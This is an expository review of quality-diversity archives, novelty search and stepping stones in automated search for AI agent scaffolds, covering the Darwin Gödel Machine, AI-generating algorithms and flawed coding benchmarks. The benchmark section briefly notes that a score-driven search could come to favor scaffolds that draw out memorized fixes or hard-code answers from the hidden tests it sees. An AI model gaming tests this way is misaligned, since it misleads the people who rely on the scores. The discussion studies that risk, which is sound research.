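# Open-endedness and quality-diversity archives in the search for AI agent designs

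## Agent programs, design search and archives

Agent design search automatically writes new AI agent programs, scores them and builds on the results. An agent here is a program that calls a language model, gives it tools and carries out a task over several steps, such as finding and fixing a software bug. People still write most agents by hand. Having a language model write them instead raises an old question from evolutionary computing about whether the search should refine only the best program it has found or also keep an archive of earlier, often weaker programs and build on those. Researchers in open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new things, favor the archive. Their main test case so far is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code.

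### What the search can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, split an agent into a language model, with its numerical weights, and a scaffold (also called a harness), which is everything around the model. The scaffold contains the prompts (standing instructions to the model), a memory with rules for what to store and retrieve, the tools the model can call, and the control logic or workflow, which sets the order of steps, the number of retries and when the agent stops. The searches discussed here change the scaffold but keep the weights fixed, so the model is described as frozen. Ren and colleagues note that such changes are usually faster than retraining and easier to undo.

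The starting agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views and edits files but can only display or replace a whole file. The search later found ways to view a range of lines, to replace a single string, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. It also added a simple check that restarts the agent, for at most three attempts in all, if its answer is empty or changes only tests.

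Changes to an agent's scaffold can greatly affect its performance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, on the same 500 repair tasks in two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of them in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features. The gap may be an extreme case, since the scaffold with more features had been used to train a different model. But it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' remark that a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse an agent in another. A designer cannot reliably predict which change will help and has to run the agent to find out.

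The search is practical because a scaffold is ordinary source code. A language model can read it and write a changed version, a computer can run the result, and a benchmark can score it. Zhang and colleagues use Python, which can express any computation, so the search could in principle reach every possible agent design. Older self-improving systems had to search through assembly-like code or raw weights, as Ren and colleagues point out, whereas a language model proposes changes that a programmer can understand. But those changes can break an agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, only 51.3% of the agents it generated could still edit code.

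### One turn of the search

The search starts from one or a few agents and repeats a loop. It first selects an existing design (the parent). The agent that writes the changes, called the meta agent, then produces a modified copy (the child). The search runs the child on a set of tasks, records its score, and either stores or discards the child.

Some systems use a separate, unchanging program as the meta agent, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine the parent modifies its own code with help from another model. That model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, picks one improvement that might help in general, and writes it up like a user's request to a software project. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the request, which produces a child. If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, it goes into the archive, whatever its score. The agents cannot alter the loop itself,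 including its rules for choosing parents and keeping children. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations of this loop, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Versions of this loop can differ in which designs they keep available and how they choose the next parent from them. The available designs form the population. Many evolutionary algorithms keep the population at a fixed size by dropping weak members. A stricter search can keep only the latest working child, so that each design replaces the one before it. Greedy search always uses the highest-scoring design as the parent. It may store weaker designs in an archive, but it doesn't use them as parents.

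Greedy search can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves even though better designs exist further away. Suppose an agent that makes one attempt per task solves 40% of its tasks. Its child makes three attempts and submits the last one, which gains nothing and sometimes exceeds the time limit, so it scores 37%. If a second change has a model compare the three attempts and submit the best, the score rises to 48%. A greedy search always returns to the 40% design, so it reaches 48% only if one edit happens to make both changes. This is more likely with a language model than with random mutations, because a language model can rewrite much of the code at once. How often a search gets stuck depends on how large a change its meta agent can make in one step, and a stronger model may need less help from an archive.

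A search might keep designs other than the best for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues argue that a system which judges changes by test results alone can get stuck in a local optimum, and that a weaker design may be a stepping stone, valuable mainly because it leads to a better one later. Second, scores are noisy, so the design in second place may really be the better one. However, turns spent on weak parents leave fewer for the strongest, and most weak designs presumably never lead to better ones. An archive is therefore worthwhile only if it produces gains that a greedy search with the same model, tasks and budget would have missed.

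### SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

Most of the evidence comes from two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench dates from 2023 and has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including 850 from the web framework Django, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Each problem starts from a fault report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub that the project's programmers later resolved. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check its changes. Some fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, others check that nothing else has broken, and the agent gets credit only if all of them pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that OpenAI released in August 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and the review left 500 that looked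 solvable and fair.

Polyglot is a benchmark from Aider (2024), an open-source coding assistant project. Its tasks are C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust exercises from Exercism, a site where people learn to program. Aider tested seven models on all 697 exercises in those languages and kept the 225 that at most three models solved. Most exercises require a solution written from scratch in a single file, while a SWE-bench repair may require changes to several files. Under the usual scoring, described in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model gets a second attempt after seeing the test results from its first. Zhang and colleagues allow one attempt and do not show the model any test results, so their scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard. Polyglot is also easier for newer models. OpenAI's o1 led with 62% when the benchmark appeared, and Steel.dev's *Coding agent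 benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 88.0%.

SWE-bench Verified has worse problems. OpenAI, which published the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a new function by a name that is not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, and the audit did not cover the rest of the benchmark.

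The other problem is that models are exposed to the benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The research institute Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its catalogue page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

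A score of 50% from 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what agents can do now. It can still be used to compare two search methods if both use the same frozen model on the same tasks, because bad tests and remembered answers then affect both methods. Even so, a search that selects on score alone could come to favor scaffolds that draw out remembered fixes. The four problems that OpenAI prints as examples of leaked knowledge are all among the 200 on which Zhang and colleagues tested their strongest agents, but the models OpenAI probed are newer than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside those agents, so the overlap doesn't show that Sonnet remembered the fixes. A search could also favor hard-coded answers, since the model that proposes improvements in the Darwin Gödel Machine receives the hidden tests of the failed task. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of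 this. Results on Polyglot are somewhat safer from memorization, because the benchmark is less well known and, they argue, less likely to have entered training data.

### Sampling error

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible ones. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails it is

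√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and on 60 tasks about 6.5. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the 50% could stand for anything from 43% to 57% in the larger test and from 37% to 63% in the smaller.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used those two sizes. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 (against $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks, with a cheaper model), so Zhang and colleagues tested in stages. They first gave each child agent 10 tasks, to check that it could edit code, and then another 50. It went on to the remaining 140 only if it solved more than 40% of the 60 and ranked in the archive's top two. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which these are not quite. The first 60 come from Django and the documentation tool Sphinx,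 and the other 140 from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Miller shows that on reading tests, where many questions share a passage, correcting for such grouping can triple the standard error. The correction may be much smaller for software repairs, but 6.5 points is probably an underestimate.

The difference between two agents' scores is subject to the sampling error in both. If both agents score near 50% on separate sets of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points. If they attempt the same tasks, part of the error cancels, since a hard task tends to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 6.5 points on 60 tasks, or 3.5 on 200. One agent then has to lead by about 13 points on 60 tasks, or 7 on 200, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

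Some of the noise would remain even if the tasks never changed, because the same agent behaves differently from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on all 500 problems, and the gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely next word every time, did not remove the spread. The standard deviations they found, 0.7 to 1.8 points, would grow to roughly 2 to 5 points on 60 tasks.

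A search makes the problem worse by selecting the highest scorers. Suppose it tests 40 equally good child agents on the same 60 tasks, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points. The top scorer will score on average 8 to 9 points above its true rate, and a greedy search will keep building on it as though it were better than the others. Retesting on fresh tasks, as in the staged scheme, corrects some of this, but thorough retesting is expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of the full benchmark, and a gain of 1 point about 36. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, nine runs of one agent would have cost about $26,000, more than their entire search.

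## The argument for algorithms that generate AI

The interest in archives is part of a larger argument about how to build general AI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people or more so. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes that researchers spend less effort on designing intelligent machines part by part and more on an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), an automated process that starts from something simple and learns how to produce general AI. Clune, who later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, thought an AI-GA was more likely than design by hand to produce general AI first, though he was very unsure. He also thought it was the more dangerous path, because people would understand and control less of the result.

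### The manual path and the three pillars

Clune calls the usual approach the manual path. Researchers first look for the building blocks of intelligence, such as a way to store memories, a rule for exploring unfamiliar surroundings or a method of planning. Most machine-learning papers add or improve one block. Clune lists more than 50 candidates and calls the list very partial. Somebody then has to combine the right versions into one machine. A block that works well with some blocks can fail with others, and a machine made of dozens or hundreds would be very hard to debug. The successful combinations Clune knew of had about six to thirteen blocks. He also doubted that a research culture of small teams, each publishing a few papers a year, could take on a job the size of the Apollo program.

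An AI-GA would learn the blocks instead. Clune divides the work into three pillars. The first is the neural network's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. An outer search proposes an architecture, trains a network with that architecture, measures how well the network learned, and uses the result to propose another.

The second pillar is the learning algorithm, the rule by which a network changes with experience. In 2019, researchers had two main ways to learn such a rule. One uses many tasks to find starting weights from which ordinary training can learn a new task in a few steps. The other uses many tasks to train a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The trained network can then learn a new task through changes in its internal activity, while its weights stay fixed. A person still chooses the tasks in both cases.

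The third pillar removes that choice, since a program generates the tasks, their rewards and the order in which an agent meets them. Clune considers this the least studied pillar and probably the hardest. A target-task generator produces whatever training makes a learner better at a goal people have set. In one early experiment of this kind, a network generated images that were unrecognizable to people. A second network learned to recognize handwritten digits from these images four times faster than from real examples.

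An open-ended generator keeps adding new challenges, along with agents that can solve them, without working toward a final goal. Its designers expect general AI to appear eventually among the solutions. Clune prefers this version when the aim is as distant as general AI. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work on novelty influenced him, breeding bacteria for their IQ scores would never lead to human intelligence, because the test gives no useful signal until the learner is about as intelligent as a child.

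### Four premises

Put as a list, the argument has these premises:

1. Learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones once there is enough data and computing power.
2. The building blocks of intelligence are too many, and affect one another too much, for people to find and assemble by hand.
3. Evolution shows that a simple, open-ended process can produce general intelligence.
4. Computing power will become sufficient to run an artificial version of that process.

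If all four are true, an algorithm that learns the architecture, the learning rule and the environments should reach general AI, and may do so before people finish building it by hand.

Computer vision is Clune's main example of learning replacing hand design. For decades programmers wrote the code that picked out edges and textures in an image, and a learning program then worked with those features. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features directly from images and did better. By 2019 an automated search had also designed the network architecture with the best score on ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) adds an example from language models. Learned loss functions, which measure the error that training tries to reduce, beat most hand-designed ones at aligning these models with what people want.

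Most of this history, however, concerns what a network knows rather than the machinery that does the learning. In vision, people still chose the training method and the images. People also designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, and they decide what text goes into training. There is strong evidence that learning replaces hand-coded knowledge, but weaker evidence that automated search will replace people as designers of the learning machinery, because its successes come mostly from problems with a clear score, such as image classification.

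The premise about building blocks has held up less well. Clune himself considered that a few blocks might be enough, just as physicists found that one simpler theory could replace several separate pieces. Large language models have made this much more plausible, because a single architecture trained mainly to predict the next word of human text acquired a wide range of skills. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observe that large models increasingly show behavior that researchers previously engineered through purpose-built training schemes.

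Clune replies that a system which learns everything from a few basic principles is closer to an AI-GA than to manual engineering, so its success would support his argument. But this uses the term too broadly, because people chose the architecture, training method and data of today's language models, all of which an AI-GA would learn. It seems fairer to conclude that researchers can get much further by hand than the premise implies.

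The premise holds up better for agents. Hu and colleagues apply it to the parts of a scaffold, such as step-by-step reasoning, memory, tools and self-criticism. They expect that many useful parts have yet to be invented and that the known ones can be combined in too many ways for people to try them all. The wide gap between Devstral-2's scores in two scaffolds is consistent with this view.

### Evolution and computing power

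Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and Clune treats it as proof that an AI-GA can work. Evolution began with simple replicators and was not directed toward producing a mind. New organisms created opportunities for others, as gazelles did for cheetahs, so the supply of challenges kept growing.

Evolution on Earth shows that evolution can produce observers, but it is poor evidence of how likely that is, because no observers could have arisen on a planet where evolution failed to produce them. Earth's history also doesn't show which features of evolution mattered. Researchers have tried for decades to start a similar growth of complexity in simulated worlds, and Clune admits that nothing resembling it has resulted. He blames environments that people fixed in advance, so he wants a program to generate the environments.

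Even a very large generated world can stop leading to new behavior. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. After about a month, AdA showed little new behavior because both the tasks and the agent's network were too limited.

The premise about computing power is the weakest of the four. Evolution worked on whole populations at once for billions of years, and Clune calls the computation involved unfathomable without estimating it. He argues that an AI-GA need not copy evolution in detail, and predicts that if researchers can find the principles that made evolution work, they will reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. But he does not say how large a reduction would make an AI-GA feasible, or more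 precisely how large a reduction those principles would bring.

The answer greatly affects the timing. If the computation available to a project doubles every two years, each remaining factor of ten would take another 6.6 years, and ten such factors would take 66. Clune concedes that the shortage of computing power gives the manual path an advantage, but he cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods able to use ever more computation tend to win in the long run. But large language models are also such a method, so Sutton's observation does not favor AI-GAs over them.

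### Starting from human data

An AI-GA that starts from scratch has to rediscover much of what people already know. In 2019 Clune mentioned human data as a way to speed this up. The task generator could use the internet to find images to classify, videos to imitate and textbook problems to solve.

Clune later gave human data a much larger role. His team at OpenAI trained a network on about eight years of video of people playing Minecraft, then used trial-and-error learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. Making one takes a human player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Clune thought that without the videos, even a planet-sized computer would probably not have been enough. He came to see training on human data as a fourth pillar, which would speed up the other three. "AI sees further by standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets," he said in a March 2023 interview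 that Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Jeff Clune*.

This revision reduces the need for computing power, but it weakens the argument from evolution, because evolution started without human data. The revised algorithm depends on large models that people designed, so it draws heavily on the approach that Clune had presented as its rival.

Language models also replaced random mutation as the way to vary code during the search. Hughes and colleagues suggest using them to select among the results as well, because they capture human views of what is interesting. They cite Eureka, which evolved the reward code used to train agents in complex control tasks, and FunSearch, which evolved programs that represent new mathematical results. Both worked in specific domains, and in 2024 Hughes and colleagues still considered evolving code in a more general setting an open problem.

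Hu and colleagues applied the idea to agents with a program called Meta Agent Search. A language model reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes an idea for a new one and writes it in code. The model checks twice that the design is new and makes up to five attempts to fix errors found in testing. The program then scores the agent and adds it to the archive. Compared with hand-designed agents, the best agents scored 13.6 points higher out of 100 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and improved accuracy by 14.4% on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems. Agents discovered using mathematics problems also did well on other subjects.

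The hand-designed agents in these comparisons followed widely used patterns, such as having several copies of a model debate an answer. In an experiment on visual puzzles, the search began with five of these agents in its archive, so it built on human inventions, much as Clune recommends in his fourth pillar.

### Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

Clune presents open-ended search as a promising route to general AI. Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, make the stronger claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. They define superhuman AI as a system that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that people reached their present abilities by making discoveries and building on them, so a system that surpasses people must make discoveries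 too.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot keep producing novel output indefinitely. An observer who had fully learned the patterns in the data would eventually find nothing new in what the model produced. They therefore want systems that propose hypotheses, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do.

Hughes and colleagues accept that there could be a dataset of past discoveries large enough to teach a model how to discover. But they think it would be very inefficient to collect in advance, because people seldom keep a full record of how ideas and inventions developed. They also grant that developers retrain models on new data and that a model can combine ideas in its prompt in new ways, and they see both as possible ways to make models open-ended.

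In 2024, Hughes and colleagues expected that gains from training ever larger models on passively collected data would soon level off. Progress since then is a poor test of this forecast, because developers have added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They list reinforcement learning among their routes to open-endedness.

Their argument is weakest where it moves from surpassing people to discovering things without end. A system could outdo every human at every present task, including research, then stop improving and still be superhuman. Their definition allows a system to be open-ended for a limited time, but then the conclusion is much weaker.

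The conclusion also gives little guidance on how to search. AlphaGo, one of their main examples of an open-ended system, became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. Its successive versions kept surprising expert players, who could learn from its moves, yet its training had one fixed aim, to win. So even if superhuman AI must be open-ended in this sense, the process that produces it need not reward novelty or keep an archive of weak designs.

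A search without a fixed aim also needs some direction. Peng (2021), in *A Brief Survey of Associations Between Meta-Learning and General AI*, warns that unbounded task generation may not produce the tasks that best help a learner overcome its most urgent weaknesses. Peng wants a higher-level learner to guide the generator. Clune left the same problem open, and Hughes and colleagues worry that a search through all of mathematics could end up pursuing obscure theorems. If people have to supply the guidance, they do some of the work that Clune wanted to automate.

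Peng also reports a broader objection that no computer algorithm will reach general AI, because algorithms lack causal reasoning, cannot represent knowledge that people use but cannot state, and have no place in a real social world. Peng thinks neural networks may hold some of this unstated knowledge. The objection applies equally to the manual path, so it gives no reason to prefer either path.

### What agent design search automates

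Agent design search belongs mainly to the first pillar. Hu and colleagues compare it to the automated search for network architectures, with the scaffold in place of the network. The search does not change the learning algorithm that trained the frozen model, and people usually choose the benchmark tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit their own code, so the system can also change how it makes improvements. A 2026 paper by Xiong, Hu and Clune, listed in *Jeff Clune CV*, concerns automated search over the design of an agent's memory. Memory lets an agent learn from experience while its model stays frozen, so searching for better memory designs is close to the work of the second pillar. Hoppmann and Scholz, who organize their outlook around Clune's pillars, expect large companies to combine them.

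Automated search can be useful without being open-ended. It only has to find better agents than people design, at an acceptable cost, and the scores that Hu and colleagues report are evidence that it can find them. The history of computer vision also supports automation but not open-endedness, since researchers trained vision networks toward a fixed score. Clune treats AI-GAs and open-endedness as separate ideas. An AI-GA could aim to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and stop once it succeeded. An open-ended program that composed new music forever might never produce general AI.

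To show that a search must be open-ended, researchers would have to show that optimizing the score directly fails or does worse. Clune expects this when the learner is far from its goal, but he accepts that training toward a set task can work when there is less to learn. A search over coding agents has less to learn because it starts with a language model that can already write and repair software. The benchmark can also register small gains from the beginning. Only experiments on agents can show how often a search that optimizes the benchmark score directly still gets stuck and needs an archive to escape.

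## Deceptive objectives, stepping stones and novelty search

A search that follows a score gets stuck when the score is deceptive, meaning that steadily improving it leads away from the best solutions. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backward. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't solve it in a reasonable time. By this definition, deception depends on the search's step size as well as the score.

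Suppose a base agent solves 20 of 100 tasks. Change A raises its score to 24, but no further change to that design helps. Change B lowers the score to 17, but a later change to the resulting design can raise it to 35. For example, B might add a powerful editing tool that the agent misuses until the later change adds instructions for it. A greedy search tries both A and B, keeps the design that scores 24 and never improves on it. An archive also keeps the base agent and the design that scores 17. If the search picks parents uniformly at random from these three designs, it will take three turns on average to pick the one that scores 17, and can then find the one that scores 35.

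The more weak designs there are, the more turns the search needs to find a useful one. If it picks with equal chance among ten low scorers and only one can lead to an improvement, it will need ten picks on average to reach that one, with a 35% chance of still missing it after ten. If only one in five edits to the right design produces the improvement, the average rises to 50 turns, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run had only 80. A greedy search would have spent those turns on its best design, which is better if the score is not deceptive.

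### The stepping-stone effect

The 17-point design is a stepping stone. *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites* (Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of a stepping stone as any intermediate solution that contributes to a better final one, even if it is not optimal itself. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) adds that stepping stones may not increasingly resemble the final solution, and that nobody knows them in advance. These definitions are too loose to show whether an archive helps, because almost every ancestor of a good design contributed something to it.

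A stepping-stone effect is a gain that a search makes only because it kept a design and built on it when a better one was available. To show this effect, researchers need a case where the search picked a parent other than its top scorer and a descendant of that parent produced a gain. They also need evidence that a greedy search under the same conditions would have missed the gain. This requires repeated runs of both searches, because a single run of either could succeed by chance.

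Two weaker facts can be mistaken for this effect. The first is that every design has ancestors, which is also true in a greedy search. The second is that some ancestors scored below their own parents, which shows that the search built on a weaker design, but not that it had to. If the change that raised the score from 17 to 35 would have raised the original design's score from 20 to 38, the detour through B used an extra turn and left the result three points lower. The dip may also be noise, since a score near 20% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points.

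A stepping-stone effect can also occur without a dip. If B had scored 22, it would have improved on its parent, but a greedy search would still have ignored it in favor of the design that scored 24. Counting dips in a family tree can therefore overstate or understate how much an archive contributed.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's response to deception was to stop rewarding the score. Novelty search, which they introduced in 2008, rewards behavior unlike what the search has already seen. They reason that if nobody can identify the stepping stones in advance, the search should build on anything that is really different. It works as follows:

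1. The experimenter chooses a behavior descriptor, the measured features by which the search decides that two solutions behave differently. For a robot in a maze, this could be the place where it ends up.
2. The search runs each member of the population and records its behavior.
3. It compares that behavior with the rest of the population and with an archive of past behaviors, and computes a novelty score.
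4. If the novelty score is above a threshold, the solution enters the archive.
5. The most novel members of the population reproduce, with random changes, and the cycle repeats. The search checks the original goal only to know when to stop.

The novelty score is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbors in behavior space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where x is the new behavior, μ₁ to μₖ are the k recorded behaviors closest to it, and dist measures how far apart two behaviors are. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 meters along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 meters is half a meter from each of its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 9 meters is 6 and 7 meters from its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 6.5. The position of the goal makes no difference.

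Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search differs from trying everything. First, many different neural networks will drive a robot into the same corner, and they all count as one behavior. Second, NEAT, the algorithm that varied the networks, starts with small networks and gradually adds parts, so the search uses up simple behaviors before it reaches complicated ones. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways before it has to take a step to do anything new.

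The archive in novelty search records where the search has been, but unlike an archive of agents, it doesn't supply parents, which come from the current population. When Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries, with new entries overwriting the oldest, the search did about as well. Their results are therefore evidence for rewarding unusual behavior, and only indirectly for going back to old, weak designs.

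### Mazes and a walking robot

In the maze experiment, a small neural network steers a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within a fixed time. The robot senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. Some dead ends lead close to the goal, so a search that rewards closeness tends to produce robots that end up in them. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three rewards: closeness to the goal at the end of the trial, novelty of the final position, and a random number. They ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

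On the easier maze, the novelty version and the version rewarding closeness to the goal both succeeded in every run, but novelty needed 18,274 trials on average and closeness 56,334. The random version succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while closeness did no better than random reward, succeeding in 3 runs (a later passage gives 4) compared with 4 for random reward.

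The choice of descriptor mattered. When Lehman and Stanley used closeness to the goal as the descriptor, so that the search rewarded unusual scores, it solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor treats robots in different places as the same if they are equally far from the goal. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares did much less harm. The search took about three times as long as before but still usually succeeded.

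In the second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, with only a contact sensor in each foot. A reward for distance can favor robots that fall as far forward as possible over ones that begin to swing their legs in rhythm but soon topple. The descriptor was the position of the robot's center of mass, recorded every second. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average and 13.7 at best, while those from the search for distance walked 2.88 meters on average and 6.8 at best.

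The walking result is more useful than the maze result for judging novelty search, because Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, whereas walking is a standard robotics problem. Novelty search had a much smaller advantage in walking. Its descriptor also contained timing information that the distance score lacked, although Lehman and Stanley argue that a score could not have used this information without favoring a particular style of walking.

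Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2018), in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*, give some idea of how typical the hard maze is. They generated more than 800 mazes and looked for ones where a search that rewarded closeness to the goal failed in all 50 runs and a variant of novelty search succeeded at least once. The variant also rewards a robot for getting closer to the goal than others that behave similarly. Only 60 mazes qualified. This count understates how often novelty helps, because a maze was excluded if the first search solved it even once. But even on those 60, the novelty-based search usually failed. It succeeded in an average of 5.93 runs out of 50, and on 20 of the mazes it succeeded just once.

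### Picbreeder

The best-known case for stepping stones comes from Picbreeder, a website opened in 2007 where people bred pictures. Users picked the images they liked from a set, and the program produced altered copies to choose from next. They could publish the result, and anyone could continue from a published image. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that users had published over 7,500 images after three years, 88.1% of which started from another image. The average image had about 151 generations behind it, while a person working alone usually tires after 10 to 20.

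Stanley, who helped create the site, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he found an image that looked like an alien face and began breeding from it. By chance the eyes moved down until they looked like wheels, and he ended up with a sports car. He thought he might never have produced a car if he had set out to make one. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman apply this lesson to achievement in general, which they describe as a search through everything possible. They think objectives work for modest aims, such as a better golf swing, but are less reliable for ambitious ones.

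Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the idea using six Picbreeder images as targets. They used the same algorithm and image encoding as Picbreeder but replaced the human user with a score for similarity to the target. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The search reproduced the simplest image in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never reproduced the other three, including a skull that users had reached in 74 generations.

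Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would make the problem worse. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and the early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye. A score that measured resemblance to the target more accurately would have penalized these ancestors more.

This is good evidence that a sensible-looking score can be deceptive, but weaker evidence about what to do instead, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after users had found them. They acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Picbreeder was good at producing something interesting, but people who came with a particular picture in mind often found it frustrating. Agent design search usually has a particular aim, a high benchmark score. That score also measures what an agent can do, and doesn't penalize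 an early design for looking unlike the final one.

The ratings on Picbreeder bear more directly on which parents a search should choose. Top-rated images had on average 0.37 offspring that also became top-rated, compared with 0.09 for images overall. But about four times as many users continued from a top-rated image as from an average one, so building on a top-rated image may not have made each attempt more likely to succeed. Secretan and colleagues also found that most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, and concluded that the site should keep every image. Many of those parents may not have been weak, though, because an image needed at least three ratings to qualify as top-rated and the average image had received 1.37.

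### Getting lost in large behavior spaces

A common objection to novelty search, raised in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017), is that when the space of possible behaviors is large, the search can spend most of its effort in regions that never lead to promising solutions. In one of two earlier tests of this objection, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during a trial instead of once at the end, which gave each behavior 400 dimensions. Novelty search still solved the harder maze with no significant loss of performance.

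In the other, they removed two of the maze's outer walls, so a robot could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search for closeness succeeded in 2.

The two results suggest that the number of dimensions matters less than whether a solution can behave in new ways without gaining any useful skill. A robot enclosed by walls has to steer well to reach a new place, but outside the walls it can do so by setting off at a slightly different angle. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search is poorly suited to problems without natural limits of this kind, such as pattern classification. Searching for agent programs may be another such problem, since a program can vary its output in endless trivial ways.

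Gravina and colleagues conclude that a search in a boundless space needs some pressure toward quality as well as diversity. Lehman and Stanley also recommend using a score to refine the solutions that novelty search finds, because novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution that already works. They cite a repeat of the maze experiment in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

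### Splitting the score into many objectives

A different objection is that a search can escape deception without measuring novelty. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, divide the overall score into parts and select parents that do well on different parts. One of their test problems is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The usual score is the number of squares visited before the knight breaks a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may be nothing like a complete tour. Boldi and colleagues divide the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and count the squares visited in each.

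Their search chooses parents by lexicase selection, which puts the objectives in random order and keeps only the solutions that did best on the first one. Among those, it keeps the ones that did best on the second, and so on until one solution remains or the objectives run out. It then shuffles the objectives again to choose the next parent. A solution with a poor total score can become a parent if it is the best on one of the objectives.

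Benchmark tasks could serve as the objectives for agents. If the 17-point agent solved one task that no other agent could, it would become a parent whenever that task came first in the order. The search would not need a behavior descriptor. Boldi and colleagues see needing one as a limitation of methods that measure diversity, because someone often has to know in advance which differences matter. They think a more important limitation is that such measures can steer the search away from good solutions on deceptive problems.

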